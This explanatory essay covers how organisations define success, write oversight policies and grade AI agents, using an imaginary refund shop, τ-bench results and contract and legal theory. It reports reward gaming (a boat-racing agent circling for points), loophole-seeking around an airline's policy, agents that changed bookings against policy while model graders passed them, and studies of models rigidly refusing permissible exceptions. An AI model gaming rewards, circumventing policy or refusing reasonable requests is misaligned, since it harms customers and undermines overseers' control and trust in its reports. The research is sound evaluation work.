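# How people define success and handle exceptions for deployed AI agents

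## What do people still do when an agent does the work?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions over several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three parts: a language model that makes the decisions, tools for reading data or acting (such as a database query, an email or a payment), and instructions on how to behave. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent makes a plan, takes a step, looks at the result and revises the plan, until it has finished or needs something from a person. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no agreed definition of an agent.

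Companies use agents in programming, customer service, finance and procurement. More than 80% of 200 senior executives reported agent pilots in a July 2025 McKinsey survey cited in TechTarget's *7 best practices for leading and managing agentic teams*. People still decide what counts as good work and handle the cases that the agent should not settle alone.

### Terms

A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to work on its own tasks or customers. The EU's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes (European Commission, *Article 3*). Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A shop that rents a support agent from a software company is a deployer, and one that builds its own agent can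 be both a deployer and a provider.

A success criterion is a stated condition that work must meet to count as done well, such as the customer receiving the right amount or the reply going out within an hour. An exception is a case that the agent's instructions do not settle, or that the agent is not allowed or not reliable enough to settle alone. Escalation means the agent passes an exception to a person, along with what it has found so far.

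An oversight policy determines which cases or actions a person sees, and when. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns that reviewers start to approve without looking if they are sent every action, but that nothing limits the agent if they are sent none. It recommends that the agent pause only for decisions that a person's judgement would change.

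### A routine refund

Take an imaginary online shop whose agent handles refund requests. OpenAI names refund approval as a suitable task for agents, because it involves judgement and exceptions that conventional rule-based software handles badly. Researchers have also built a test version of such a shop. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, simulated a retailer with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, gave an agent tools for reading and changing the records, and had a second language model play the customer. The agent works under a written policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints. Four of its rules matter here:

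- The agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, before doing anything else.
- It may help only one customer per conversation, and must refuse requests that concern anybody else.
- It must list the details of any change to an order and obtain an explicit yes before making it.
- It should transfer the customer to a human if, and only if, it cannot handle the request within the scope of its actions.

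Suppose the imaginary shop adopts these rules and adds three of its own. Customers have 30 days from delivery to return goods, refunds go to the card used for the purchase, and a staff member approves any refund above $200.

A customer asks to return a water bottle. The agent asks for her email address, finds her account and opens the order. The bottle arrived twelve days ago and cost $54, so the request falls inside the deadline and below the approval limit. The agent tells her which item it will take back, how much she will receive and on which card, and asks her to confirm. After she says yes, the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the item and the payment method. The order's status changes to "return requested", and the agent sends her instructions for posting the bottle.

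No staff member took part in this conversation, but staff had already chosen the 30 days, the $200 and the rule about asking first.

### A damaged gift

The next message comes from a man whose aunt gave him a lamp for his birthday. The base is cracked. He attaches a photograph and the order number from the packing slip, and asks for a refund or a replacement. The lamp cost $60, and the shop delivered it to his aunt 32 days ago.

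The agent can identify the man, but the order belongs to his aunt's account, and under the shop's policy the agent must refuse requests about other customers. Presumably the shop adopted that rule to keep strangers away from other people's orders and money. It isn't clear that the shop also meant to turn away a nephew who has the packing slip and the broken lamp.

The deadline passed two days ago. It is a sensible limit for people who change their minds, but the shop never wrote down whether it also applies to goods that arrive broken, or whether the 30 days for a gift start on delivery or on the birthday.

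A refund to the original card would go to the aunt, who would learn that her present broke. The agent can't break the rules by refunding the nephew's card instead, because the simulated shop's software returns an error for any payment method outside the customer's profile. Yao and colleagues built some of the policy's limits into the software this way. Other limits exist only as text, so only the agent's reading of the policy keeps it from breaking them.

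The rule on transfers does not help the nephew either, because the agent should transfer only what it cannot handle, and it can handle his request by refusing it. Taken literally, the policy leads to a polite refusal, but its purpose would also allow a refund to the aunt, a replacement lamp for the nephew, or a conversation with a member of staff.

The agent can look up some of the information it lacks. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is filing receipts from a business trip when a hotel charge is flagged for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it offers to fetch the company's expense policy. The refund agent can likewise look up the lamp's delivery date. But it cannot look up whether the shop would rather lose $60 or disappoint two customers, how much fraud the shop will tolerate to keep goodwill, or what the aunt would want her nephew to know. Anthropic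 treats preference and intent as matters only the user can settle, though in the refund case the preference that counts is the shop's.

The benchmark deliberately includes few cases like the lamp. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations for each task and reworked the simulated customer's instructions until only one final state of the database was correct, which allows a program to grade the result. Requests from a real shop's customers aren't reworked this way, so they may have more than one acceptable outcome.

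The shop could write a rule about gifts, which would settle many later requests. OpenAI advises deployers to anticipate common variations and add conditional steps for them. But the lamp is a gift, damaged and late, and the shop could have a clear rule for each of these conditions without having decided which rule prevails when all three apply.

### Before, during and after the work

People are involved in the agent's work at three points. Before it starts, they state the goal, the limits and the tests. Anthropic's developer guide *Customer support agent* advises defining success criteria with the support team, who know what customers ask for. To limit what an agent can reach and do, IMDA recommends giving it only the tools and data its task requires, having it follow any set procedure the task already has, and preparing a way to take it offline. Tests then check whether the agent completes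 tasks, keeps to policy and uses its tools correctly. In the shop, staff might run the agent on several hundred old requests and compare its decisions with those of experienced colleagues. If the old requests include no late, damaged gifts, the agent can pass even though nobody has thought about how it should handle them.

During the work, people answer questions, approve actions and take over cases. A question from the agent about something its instructions leave open is a clarification request. An approval prompt asks a person to allow one particular action before the agent takes it. OpenAI proposes two triggers for bringing in a person: repeated failure, as when the agent still does not understand the customer after several attempts, and high-risk actions such as large refunds, at least until the agent has proved reliable. An oversight policy for the shop on these lines could look like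 this:

| Case | What the agent does | When a person sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of up to $200, within 30 days | Pays after the customer's yes | Afterwards, in a weekly sample |
| Refund above $200 | Prepares the refund and waits | Before payment, through an approval prompt |
| Request still unclear after three attempts | Stops and hands over its findings | At once, by escalation |

This table does not cover the lamp case, because the lamp is cheap and the agent has understood the nephew. A person will see the case only if the agent recognises that its instructions do not settle what to do, or if the nephew complains.

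When people use a programming agent, much of what they still do is tell it what they want, which sometimes changes along the way. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code, its programming agent. The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%), to ask for missing passwords or access rights (12%), and to get approval before an action (11%). People most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and in 5% of cases they interrupted to change their request. These figures rely on a model's classifications and cover one company's product, and programmers work alongside their agents in a way that a shop's staff do not.

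After an agent does the work, people judge the results and change the rules. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout with continuous monitoring because no deployer can foresee every risk. TechTarget describes a similar shift for managers, from checking each output to watching trends, handling escalations and refining the agent's limits. Suppose the shop's staff read a sample of closed conversations in January and find fourteen refused requests about gifts. They add a rule to the agent's instructions that a recipient with a packing slip may have a replacement for a damaged item up to 60 days after delivery. The next cracked lamp is then a routine case. IMDA revises its own guidance in a similar way. It updated its framework with industry feedback and case studies on 20 May 2026, four months after publishing it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance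 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### When the score is good and the shop is not well served

Suppose the shop judges its agent by the share of tickets (records of customer requests) that it closes without human help. This share is a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for what the organisation wants. An agent that refuses the nephew closes his ticket in two minutes, and so does one that refunds anyone who asks. Both could score 100%, although the first drives customers away and the second gives away the shop's money. An agent that passes the request about the lamp to a member of staff scores lower, even though the owner may well prefer that.

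More careful measures narrow this gap but don't close it. A run in τ-bench passes if the final database matches the correct one and the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a passing run may still have broken the policy, since the agent could have issued the return without waiting for the customer to confirm. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* similarly argues that, at the company level, a pilot can show that an agent completes a task without settling who owns the result, where exceptions go and which business outcome should improve.

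A low score can also be misleading. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 dealt with passengers who wanted to change basic economy flights, which the airline's policy forbids. The model found ways around the ban, either by treating cancelling and rebooking as something other than a change or by upgrading the passenger to a cabin class that allows changes. The rubric required a refusal, so the model lost marks. Anthropic engineers nevertheless judged that, on the flight-booking problem, it had found a better solution for the user. According to the company's report on the model, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that it was intended to prevent any path to a change.

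Whether the model did well depends on whether one asks the passenger or the airline, and on who wrote the test. The original τ-bench paper illustrates correct conduct with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight and proposes to cancel and rebook instead. The tasks may differ in detail, but benchmarks seem to differ on what counts as a loophole and what counts as good service.

The shop and any other deployer face several questions. If the agent is capable enough to find loopholes in an airline's policy, why can't it work out what the shop would count as success? How can the shop write down what it wants in a form that someone can check? Staff cannot read every conversation, so which ones should they see, and will the agent recognise a case like the lamp and ask them about it? Will the people who do these jobs notice when the agent's confident recommendation is wrong? Companies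 have already given agents too much freedom in some cases and too little in others, so what can other deployers learn from the consequences? As models improve, do people step in less often, and which of their tasks, if any, remain?

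## Why can a capable agent not settle for itself what counts as success?

An agent that can find a way around an airline's ban on flight changes can presumably also work out much of what a refund policy is for. The shop would still have to decide what to do about the nephew's lamp. Today's models cause part of this problem because they often read rules too strictly. But economists and legal philosophers described most of the problem decades ago, when people did the work, and a better model removes only some of it.

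### Instructions have gaps, as contracts do

A company instructing an agent is much like one hiring a person. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. For the shop, such a contract would include a line on what to do when the recipient of a gift lamp reports on day 32 that it arrived cracked.

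Nobody writes a contract that covers every situation. The drafters cannot think of them all, and a rule for a rare one may cost more to work out than it will save. Some facts are hard to verify, such as whether a lamp cracked in the post or after it arrived. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a court to fill it. Even a contract that looks complete usually isn't. If a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side means that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, or that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop.

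Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same limits apply to a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The shop's policy is text rather than a formula, but its staff had as little reason to anticipate late, damaged gifts as OpenAI's researchers had to anticipate circling boats.

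People cope with gaps in a contract because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that otherwise she would have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem for long. The vase would hardly matter if the boxes contained equipment for trauma patients, but it would matter again if the patients considered it sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should build systems that can infer a community's norms, because nobody could write them all down.

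This work dates from 2018. A current language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, would very probably steer around the vase. The lamp is harder because custom suggests both that a decent shop replaces broken goods and that it doesn't act on one customer's order at someone else's request.

### What the shop measures draws effort from what it does not

Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, observes that people and animals find out which activities earn rewards and then do those, or pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, turn this into a mathematical argument to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even where they have good measures of output. They argue that most jobs consist of several tasks that compete for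 the worker's attention, and that the employer can measure only some of them. For example, teachers paid by test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

For example, suppose a support worker at the shop divides an eight-hour day between closing tickets, which the shop counts, and looking into unusual cases, which it cannot measure. Suppose also that the dollar value of her day is 10 times the hours she spends on tickets times the hours she spends on unusual cases. On a fixed wage, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she spends four hours on each, as the owner asks, and her day is worth 10 × 4 × 4 = $160.

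The shop now offers her 50 cents for each ticket she closes. She can close six an hour, so she earns an extra $3 for an hour of tickets and nothing extra for an hour of unusual cases. She stays two hours longer and spends all ten hours on tickets. Her day is worth 10 × 10 × 0 = $0, and the shop owes her a $30 bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result. If a job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, and attention to one task takes attention away from the other, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Whether a bonus helps depends heavily on how vital the unmeasured task is. Suppose each hour of tickets were worth another $40, even if nobody worked on the unusual cases. Ten hours of tickets and nothing else would bring in $400, while the best division of an eight-hour day (six hours on tickets and two on unusual cases) would bring in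 $360, so the shop would gain from the bonus even after paying the $30.

An AI agent does not work for a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the incentive problem disappears when employer and worker share the same objective. But the way people train or choose an agent can have the same effect as a bonus. Suppose the shop tries twenty versions of its agent's instructions and keeps the one that closes the most tickets. If that version turns away every nephew, the shop has selected for that behavior even though nobody wanted it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest that designers should sometimes reward a measurable result less than they could. For example, a self-driving car that is rewarded too much for speed may learn little about making room for other drivers, which is much harder to score.

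Employers can also change how they divide tasks into jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer does best to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only in the first. The shop could do this by scoring its agent on routine refunds and leaving unusual cases to a person on a fixed wage, if someone can tell which cases are unusual.

### Some of the relevant knowledge never reaches the agent

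An agent cannot look up facts that nobody wrote down, and it may have no reason to ask about them. For example, a colleague in the warehouse may know that last Tuesday's lamps were shipped without padding, or a support worker may remember that the aunt has bought from the shop for years and hates a fuss.

Hayek (1945) based his argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* on this kind of knowledge, which he called knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. A planner who relies on statistics misses such opportunities, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that planners must leave these decisions to the "man on the spot".

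It isn't obvious who the man on the spot is in the shop. The agent has the nephew's message and photograph, while the owner may see only monthly totals, so in this respect Hayek's argument supports giving the agent more freedom. But Hayek added that the man on the spot also needs to know how his decision fits into the wider system. In a market, prices carry much of that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without having to learn why. Inside the shop, no price shows the agent how much the owner values the aunt's goodwill.

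### General rules leave new cases open

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart says rules have an open texture, meaning that however smoothly they work in ordinary cases, at some point their application becomes uncertain. Further rules about interpretation can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

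Language is only part of the cause. Hart argues that rule-makers' aims are also partly unsettled, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts. The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than drivers' convenience, but they had not considered whether it mattered more than the pleasure of children with toy cars. When the first toy car arrives, somebody has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite.

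The same may be true of the shop's return policy. If the owner never thought about late, damaged gifts, she has no intention about them for an agent to find, however well it searches.

Lon Fuller, who debated these questions with Hart in 1958, went further and held that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself, according to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008). On that view, even the refund for the water bottle depended on an understanding of the return policy's purpose, and it looked automatic only because nobody would have disagreed.

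Hart also warned against formalism, which fixes a rule's meaning in advance so that nobody has to choose later. This makes decisions predictable, but it settles future cases before anyone knows their details. Language models appear to have been markedly formalist. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) tested 303 Americans and thirteen models on ten situations in which a policy blocked a reasonable request, with six degrees of severity for each. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was already torn when it arrived. The models refused the return most of the time, whereas 72.7% of the human participants would have processed it. In another, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the price is $10.01. Most people (92.3%) would have bought the flour. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, declined,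 and its stated reason was that paying the extra cent would not respect the friend's wishes.

People also took the size of the breach into account. Most (59.6%) approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, and 90.6% refused one 15 miles outside it. The models mostly refused both small and large breaches, although Google's Gemini models were more flexible than the others. All of these models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and the later Claude model that found a way around the airline's policy was not too strict.

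### The people affected want different things

The nephew wants a lamp that works, and his aunt may prefer never to hear about the broken one. The support staff want fewer angry messages. The owner wants to protect her money and her reputation, and a regulator would want to know whether the shop respects customers' legal rights over faulty goods.

An agent that knew all of this would still need a way to combine it. Suppose, unrealistically, that one could score each person's satisfaction from 0 to 10, and that the agent had exactly the right scores for three of them:

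| Outcome | Nephew | Aunt | Owner | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Refund the aunt's card | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Send the nephew a new lamp | 9 | 8 | 2 | 19 | 2 |

The agent should refuse if only the owner's satisfaction counts, send a new lamp if the goal is to maximise the total, and refund the aunt if the goal is to do the best it can for whoever comes off worst. Better information would make the numbers in the table more accurate, but the agent still would not know which column to use. Economists call a rule for combining people's interests a social welfare function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, point out that individuals' assessments of their own welfare cannot by themselves produce a coherent one. People also have to judge collectively which values to pursue, and some will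 be unhappy with the result.

An organisation may even have good reasons to leave such a conflict unresolved. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr that organisations often need to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward system that looks inconsistent can make sense. The shop might count closed tickets to keep costs down and still tell its staff to take their time with upset customers. An agent that pursued only one of these goals would have changed the shop's policy.

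### Could the agent infer what people want?

A serious objection is that a good model could infer what the shop wants from its old tickets, its staff's corrections and its customers' replies. People rarely tell a good colleague everything they want, and she works it out from what they have done before and how they react to her work. If the model infers this well enough, the shop might not need to define success at all.

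*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses the idea mathematically as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. The robot starts with a range of possible preferences and narrows it down by watching what the person does. Both gain when the robot learns, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask.

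In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she thought only of her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that takes this choice as a direct display of her preferences will overestimate how much she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each lowers the value of her own output by 0.04 but raises the value of the robot's by 3.2.

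*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the method more practical by reducing the required computation by an exponential factor and relaxing the assumption that the person behaves rationally.

DiSorbo and colleagues found that examples of human judgement help language models more than general advice does. Instructions to reason like a virtue ethicist or a consequentialist changed little, because the models used either theory to justify refusing. Asking one of the smaller models to reason in steps reduced the average gap between its refusal rates and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Training GPT-4o further on 50 people's answers and explanations for one situation reduced its gap from 42.6 points to 15.9. The gap was 23.6 points on situations that were not in the extra training,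 so the model had learned more than the answer to one question. Training on yes-or-no answers alone worked less well for GPT-4o (29.3 points), but slightly better than training with explanations for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This is good evidence against treating the models' strictness as permanent. It also suggests that an agent can infer much of what a shop's instructions leave out. If staff have replaced the last forty damaged gifts, an agent with access to the records doesn't need a written rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend something similar, but they want systems to learn a community's norms, which they consider different from learning one person's preferences.

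Inferring what a person wants also helps when measures are misleading. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot's objective is whatever the person actually values, so it gains nothing by closing tickets that she would rather keep open. But people have to train a real agent to behave this way and then check that it does, and both require something they can measure.

An agent can gain local knowledge by reading the original messages, rather than relying on the summary statistics that worried Hayek, and by asking the warehouse about the padding. It still can't learn facts that nobody recorded unless it notices that something is missing, an ability that researchers can test.

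Open texture is harder to resolve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person knows her preferences from the start and that they don't change, but Hart argues that in a new case there may be no settled preference to discover. The agent could still predict what the owner would decide if she thought about it, and with a long record of her decisions it might usually be right. But where she could reasonably decide either way, even a perfect forecast gives only the probability of each decision. The torn shirt raises the same problem, since 27.3% of the participants would have refused the return. A model could match that rate exactly across a thousand customers and still have no reason to refuse a particular one. The participants were also members of the public, and DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may follow policy more closely and that strictness can be preferable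 where exceptions have legal consequences.

Inferring preferences helps least when people disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people with different preferences. The robot can no longer satisfy everyone, so its designers have to give it a social welfare function before it can start.

People also have a reason to mislead an agent that learns from several of them. Fickinger and colleagues adapted a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people care much more about what the robot will do later than about the demonstrations they give it. Under any fixed method of learning from demonstrations, one person's best demonstration generally depends on what the others do, unless the method allows only two possible outcomes or lets a single person decide. In a simulation with two people, one of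 them did best by demonstrating honestly when the other's preferences were compatible with hers, and by misleading the robot when they conflicted. In the shop, a support worker who thinks the owner is stingy could approve every doubtful refund for a month so that the agent learns to be generous.

A later paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), showed that people's work does reveal their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through that work. A shop whose agent learns from a hundred human decisions and then handles ten thousand refunds is far from meeting that condition, and gets further from it as it hands over more work.

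### Knowing what is wanted and having the authority to decide

Even if the agent can predict the owner's decision about the lamp better than her staff can, that doesn't by itself give it permission to act on the prediction. Similarly, an accountant may know that the owner would approve a payment and still need her signature.

The owner could delegate this decision too, by telling the agent to do whatever it thinks fairest with any damaged gift under $100. Organisations routinely give human managers this kind of discretion, and Hart describes legislatures that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leave a specialised body to work out what that means. Economic theory also offers some support for delegating. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, someone must have the authority to decide in situations a contract doesn't cover, and ownership should go to the party whose decisions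 in those situations have the greater effect on joint profit. The extreme case is selling the firm to the worker, which they compare to giving an AI system the full range of values behind its task instead of a score for the task alone.

Delegation looks sensible for a $60 lamp, but the owner still decides how far the agent's discretion extends and when to take it back. She also faces consequences that the agent does not. If the shop's agent treats nephews badly, they will complain to her. A human manager who abuses their discretion may lose their job or have to pay damages, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such penalties would be difficult to transfer to AI systems.

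How much this matters depends on what accountability is for. If its only purpose is to produce better decisions, an agent's long record of good decisions is a reason to delegate more to it. If customers are also entitled to a person who can justify a decision and change it, improving the agent's accuracy doesn't give them one.

Authority can also shift without anyone intending it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to decide in practice. Suppose a supervisor must approve every refund above $200 but sees only the agent's summary. The supervisor has the right to refuse but little basis for doing so. In practice the agent decides, although the owner may believe she never delegated anything.

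### What a perfect worker would still need

A worker that reasoned without error, had no interests of its own and had read every record the shop keeps would buy the flour at $10.01 and take back the torn shirt. The strictness that DiSorbo and colleagues measured is a limit of particular models, so this worker would not share it. It also would not pursue closed tickets for their own sake, though the owner would still need a way to find out that her worker was like this. Custom and past decisions would fill most gaps in its instructions.

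A capable agent would still lack any information that nobody had recorded. Any worker would have the same limit, but it is a mild one, because asking the right person in the warehouse removes it.

Even a perfect worker would face open texture and conflicting interests, because neither comes from a weakness in the worker. If the owner has never decided how to treat late, damaged gifts, the worker can tell her how each option would affect the nephew, the aunt and the shop, and which one she will probably choose. It could also choose for her if she has given it that power, but she would then be accountable for having given it.

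## How is success written down and checked?

The owner of the imaginary refund shop wants her agent to treat customers fairly without giving money away. Her staff can't check a conversation against an aim like that. To turn it into a test, they have to list what to measure in each case, agree on which results together count as success, choose the cases, decide who grades them, and revise the test when it goes wrong.

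### Deciding what to measure

Treating customers fairly could mean that they receive what the policy promises, that they get an answer within an hour, or that they don't have to ask twice. Each of these can become a success criterion if someone can answer it with a yes or no from the shop's records. The staff might start with four questions:

- Did the ticket stay closed for 30 days?
- Did the agent keep to the written policy, including the rule about asking for a yes first?
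- Did the right amount go to the right card?
- Would an experienced colleague have made the same decision?

A program can look up whether a ticket stayed closed and where the money went, but somebody has to read the conversation to judge whether a colleague would have decided differently. That question takes the most work to answer, so people are most likely to drop it from the list of checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that work nobody measures gets neglected when other work is measured and rewarded.

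Even the simplest question involves a choice, such as how long a ticket must stay closed before it counts as a success. If the shop waited only three days, it would count a ticket as a success even if the customer complained after a week that her refund never arrived.

### One agent, three scores

Suppose the shop starts with just two measurements, whether the ticket stayed closed and whether the agent kept to the policy. It applies them to 1,000 refund requests:

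| | Kept to policy | Broke policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed closed | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Reopened or never closed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The shop still needs a success rule, which combines the measurements of one case into a verdict of success or failure. For the same work, the agent scores 90% if success means the ticket stays closed, 84% if it means the conversation stayed within policy, and 78% if it requires both.

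The 120 tickets that stayed closed even though the agent broke the policy may include refunds for goods returned far too late, which those customers had no reason to complain about. The 60 reopened tickets in which the agent followed the policy may include correct refusals that customers disputed. Whether the shop should count such a refusal as a failure depends on what it wants from the agent, which the table doesn't show.

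The shop also has to record both measurements for each request. If it knew only the totals of 900 and 840, the number of requests that passed both tests could be anything from 740 to 840.

The success rule can also determine which agent the shop uses. Suppose a new version keeps 940 tickets closed but handles only 750 of them within policy. It scores four percentage points higher than the old version if the shop counts all closed tickets, but three points lower if the shop counts only those handled within policy.

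Some criteria also matter more than others. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners write tests for a language model's output. One of them said some criteria can fail now and then, while others "must absolutely pass". The shop could fail any conversation in which the agent pays the wrong person, whatever else went well, but tolerate a few late replies.

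The shop must also decide how to count escalations. Suppose 50 of the 220 requests that failed the combined rule were unusual cases that the agent rightly passed to staff. The agent scores 78% if the shop counts these as failures, 82% if it leaves them out (780 of 950), and 83% if it counts them as successes. Counting them as failures would favour versions of the agent that don't ask for help.

If the agent politely refuses the nephew with the cracked lamp and he gives up, even the combined rule counts his case as one of the 780 successes.

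### Choosing the cases

The staff can't read 1,000 conversations every week, so they need a sample. If they pick 100 at random and the true success rate is 78%, their result will usually be within about eight points of that. A sample of 100 is therefore too small to show that one version is three points better than another. If they could check all 1,000 and used them to estimate the success rate for the shop's future work, the margin would be under three points.

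Random samples can also miss rare cases. If ten of the 1,000 requests concern late, damaged gifts, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 35% of the time. The staff can avoid this by sampling unusual requests separately. Suppose 950 of the requests are routine and 50 are unusual. The staff read 50 of each and find that the agent handled 40 of the routine ones and 20 of the unusual ones successfully. That is 60 out of 100, but unusual requests make up half of this sample and only 5% of the shop's work. Weighting each group by its real share gives an overall success rate of 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 40% = 78%. The agent fails most of the unusual requests, which the staff couldn't tell from the overall rate alone.

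Repeating the same test cases many times does not make up for a lack of variety. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) analysed 2,160 simulated conversations between customers and agents, drawn from 90 tasks that were each run 24 times. Conversations about the same task tend to go the same way, so Im calculated the margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single conversations.

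### Who grades the cases

A program, a person or another AI model can grade an agent. Im's study compared all three on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with two OpenAI models from 2025 as the agents. The benchmark's own program, which compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key, passed 1,153 of the 2,160 conversations, or 53%.

A deployed agent usually has no answer key, because nobody has worked out the right result for each customer in advance. Many companies therefore use a model grader, a language model that reads the record of a case and judges it. Im's model grader was given the conversation and the agent's tool calls, but not the answer key or the airline's or shop's policy. It passed 2,065 conversations, or 96%.

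When the model grader graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's program on only 56.2% of conversations, so its consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were correct.

In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow him to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway. The conversation ended politely, and the model grader passed it.

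To find out which automatic verdicts were right, Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the verdicts. Extrapolated to the full set, their labels suggest that the model grader wrongly passed about 40% of conversations and wrongly failed 2%, judged by whether the agent had dealt correctly with the customer's request. The answer key was much more accurate, wrongly passing 7% and wrongly failing 11%.

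In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent changed the database when it should have changed nothing. The model grader passed all 11, and giving it the policy made no difference. The strongest of the three models that Im tried as graders still passed six. When given the policy, that model caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the two people considered correct, so a shop using it would have to reread nearly every conversation.

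A very simple program also caught all 11. It compares whether the task required a change to the database with whether the database changed. The refund shop could do the same by marking each type of request as one that should or should not end in a payment, then checking the marks against its bank records. Somebody must first decide which types of request deserve a payment, and the program would miss a refund of the wrong amount. But it is cheap and catches the mistake that costs the shop money.

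Eleven cases is a small sample, and the agents are older models that may make different mistakes from current ones. But the model grader's much larger disagreement with the answer key is also evidence against relying on a model grader alone. Of the 1,007 conversations that failed when checked against the answer key, the model grader passed 929.

Human judgment is fallible too. Im and the colleague agreed on 84% of the conversations when they judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but on only 65% when they judged whether it had followed the policy. They met and made the policy criterion more precise, counting a conversation as compliant if its final result was, even if the agent had corrected a misstep along the way. When they judged again, they agreed on 74%.

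The 74.2% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because both now answered "compliant" so often that they would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement on chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (74.2 − 62.8) / (100 − 62.8), or about 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The shop's 84% has the same problem, because if two members of staff can read the same policy and disagree about a quarter of the conversations, the number of requests within policy depends partly on who counted them.

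None of the four automatic methods that Im tested judged policy compliance well. Each, including the answer key, matched the final human labels at most 67% of the time, while a rule that called every conversation compliant would have matched them 69% of the time.

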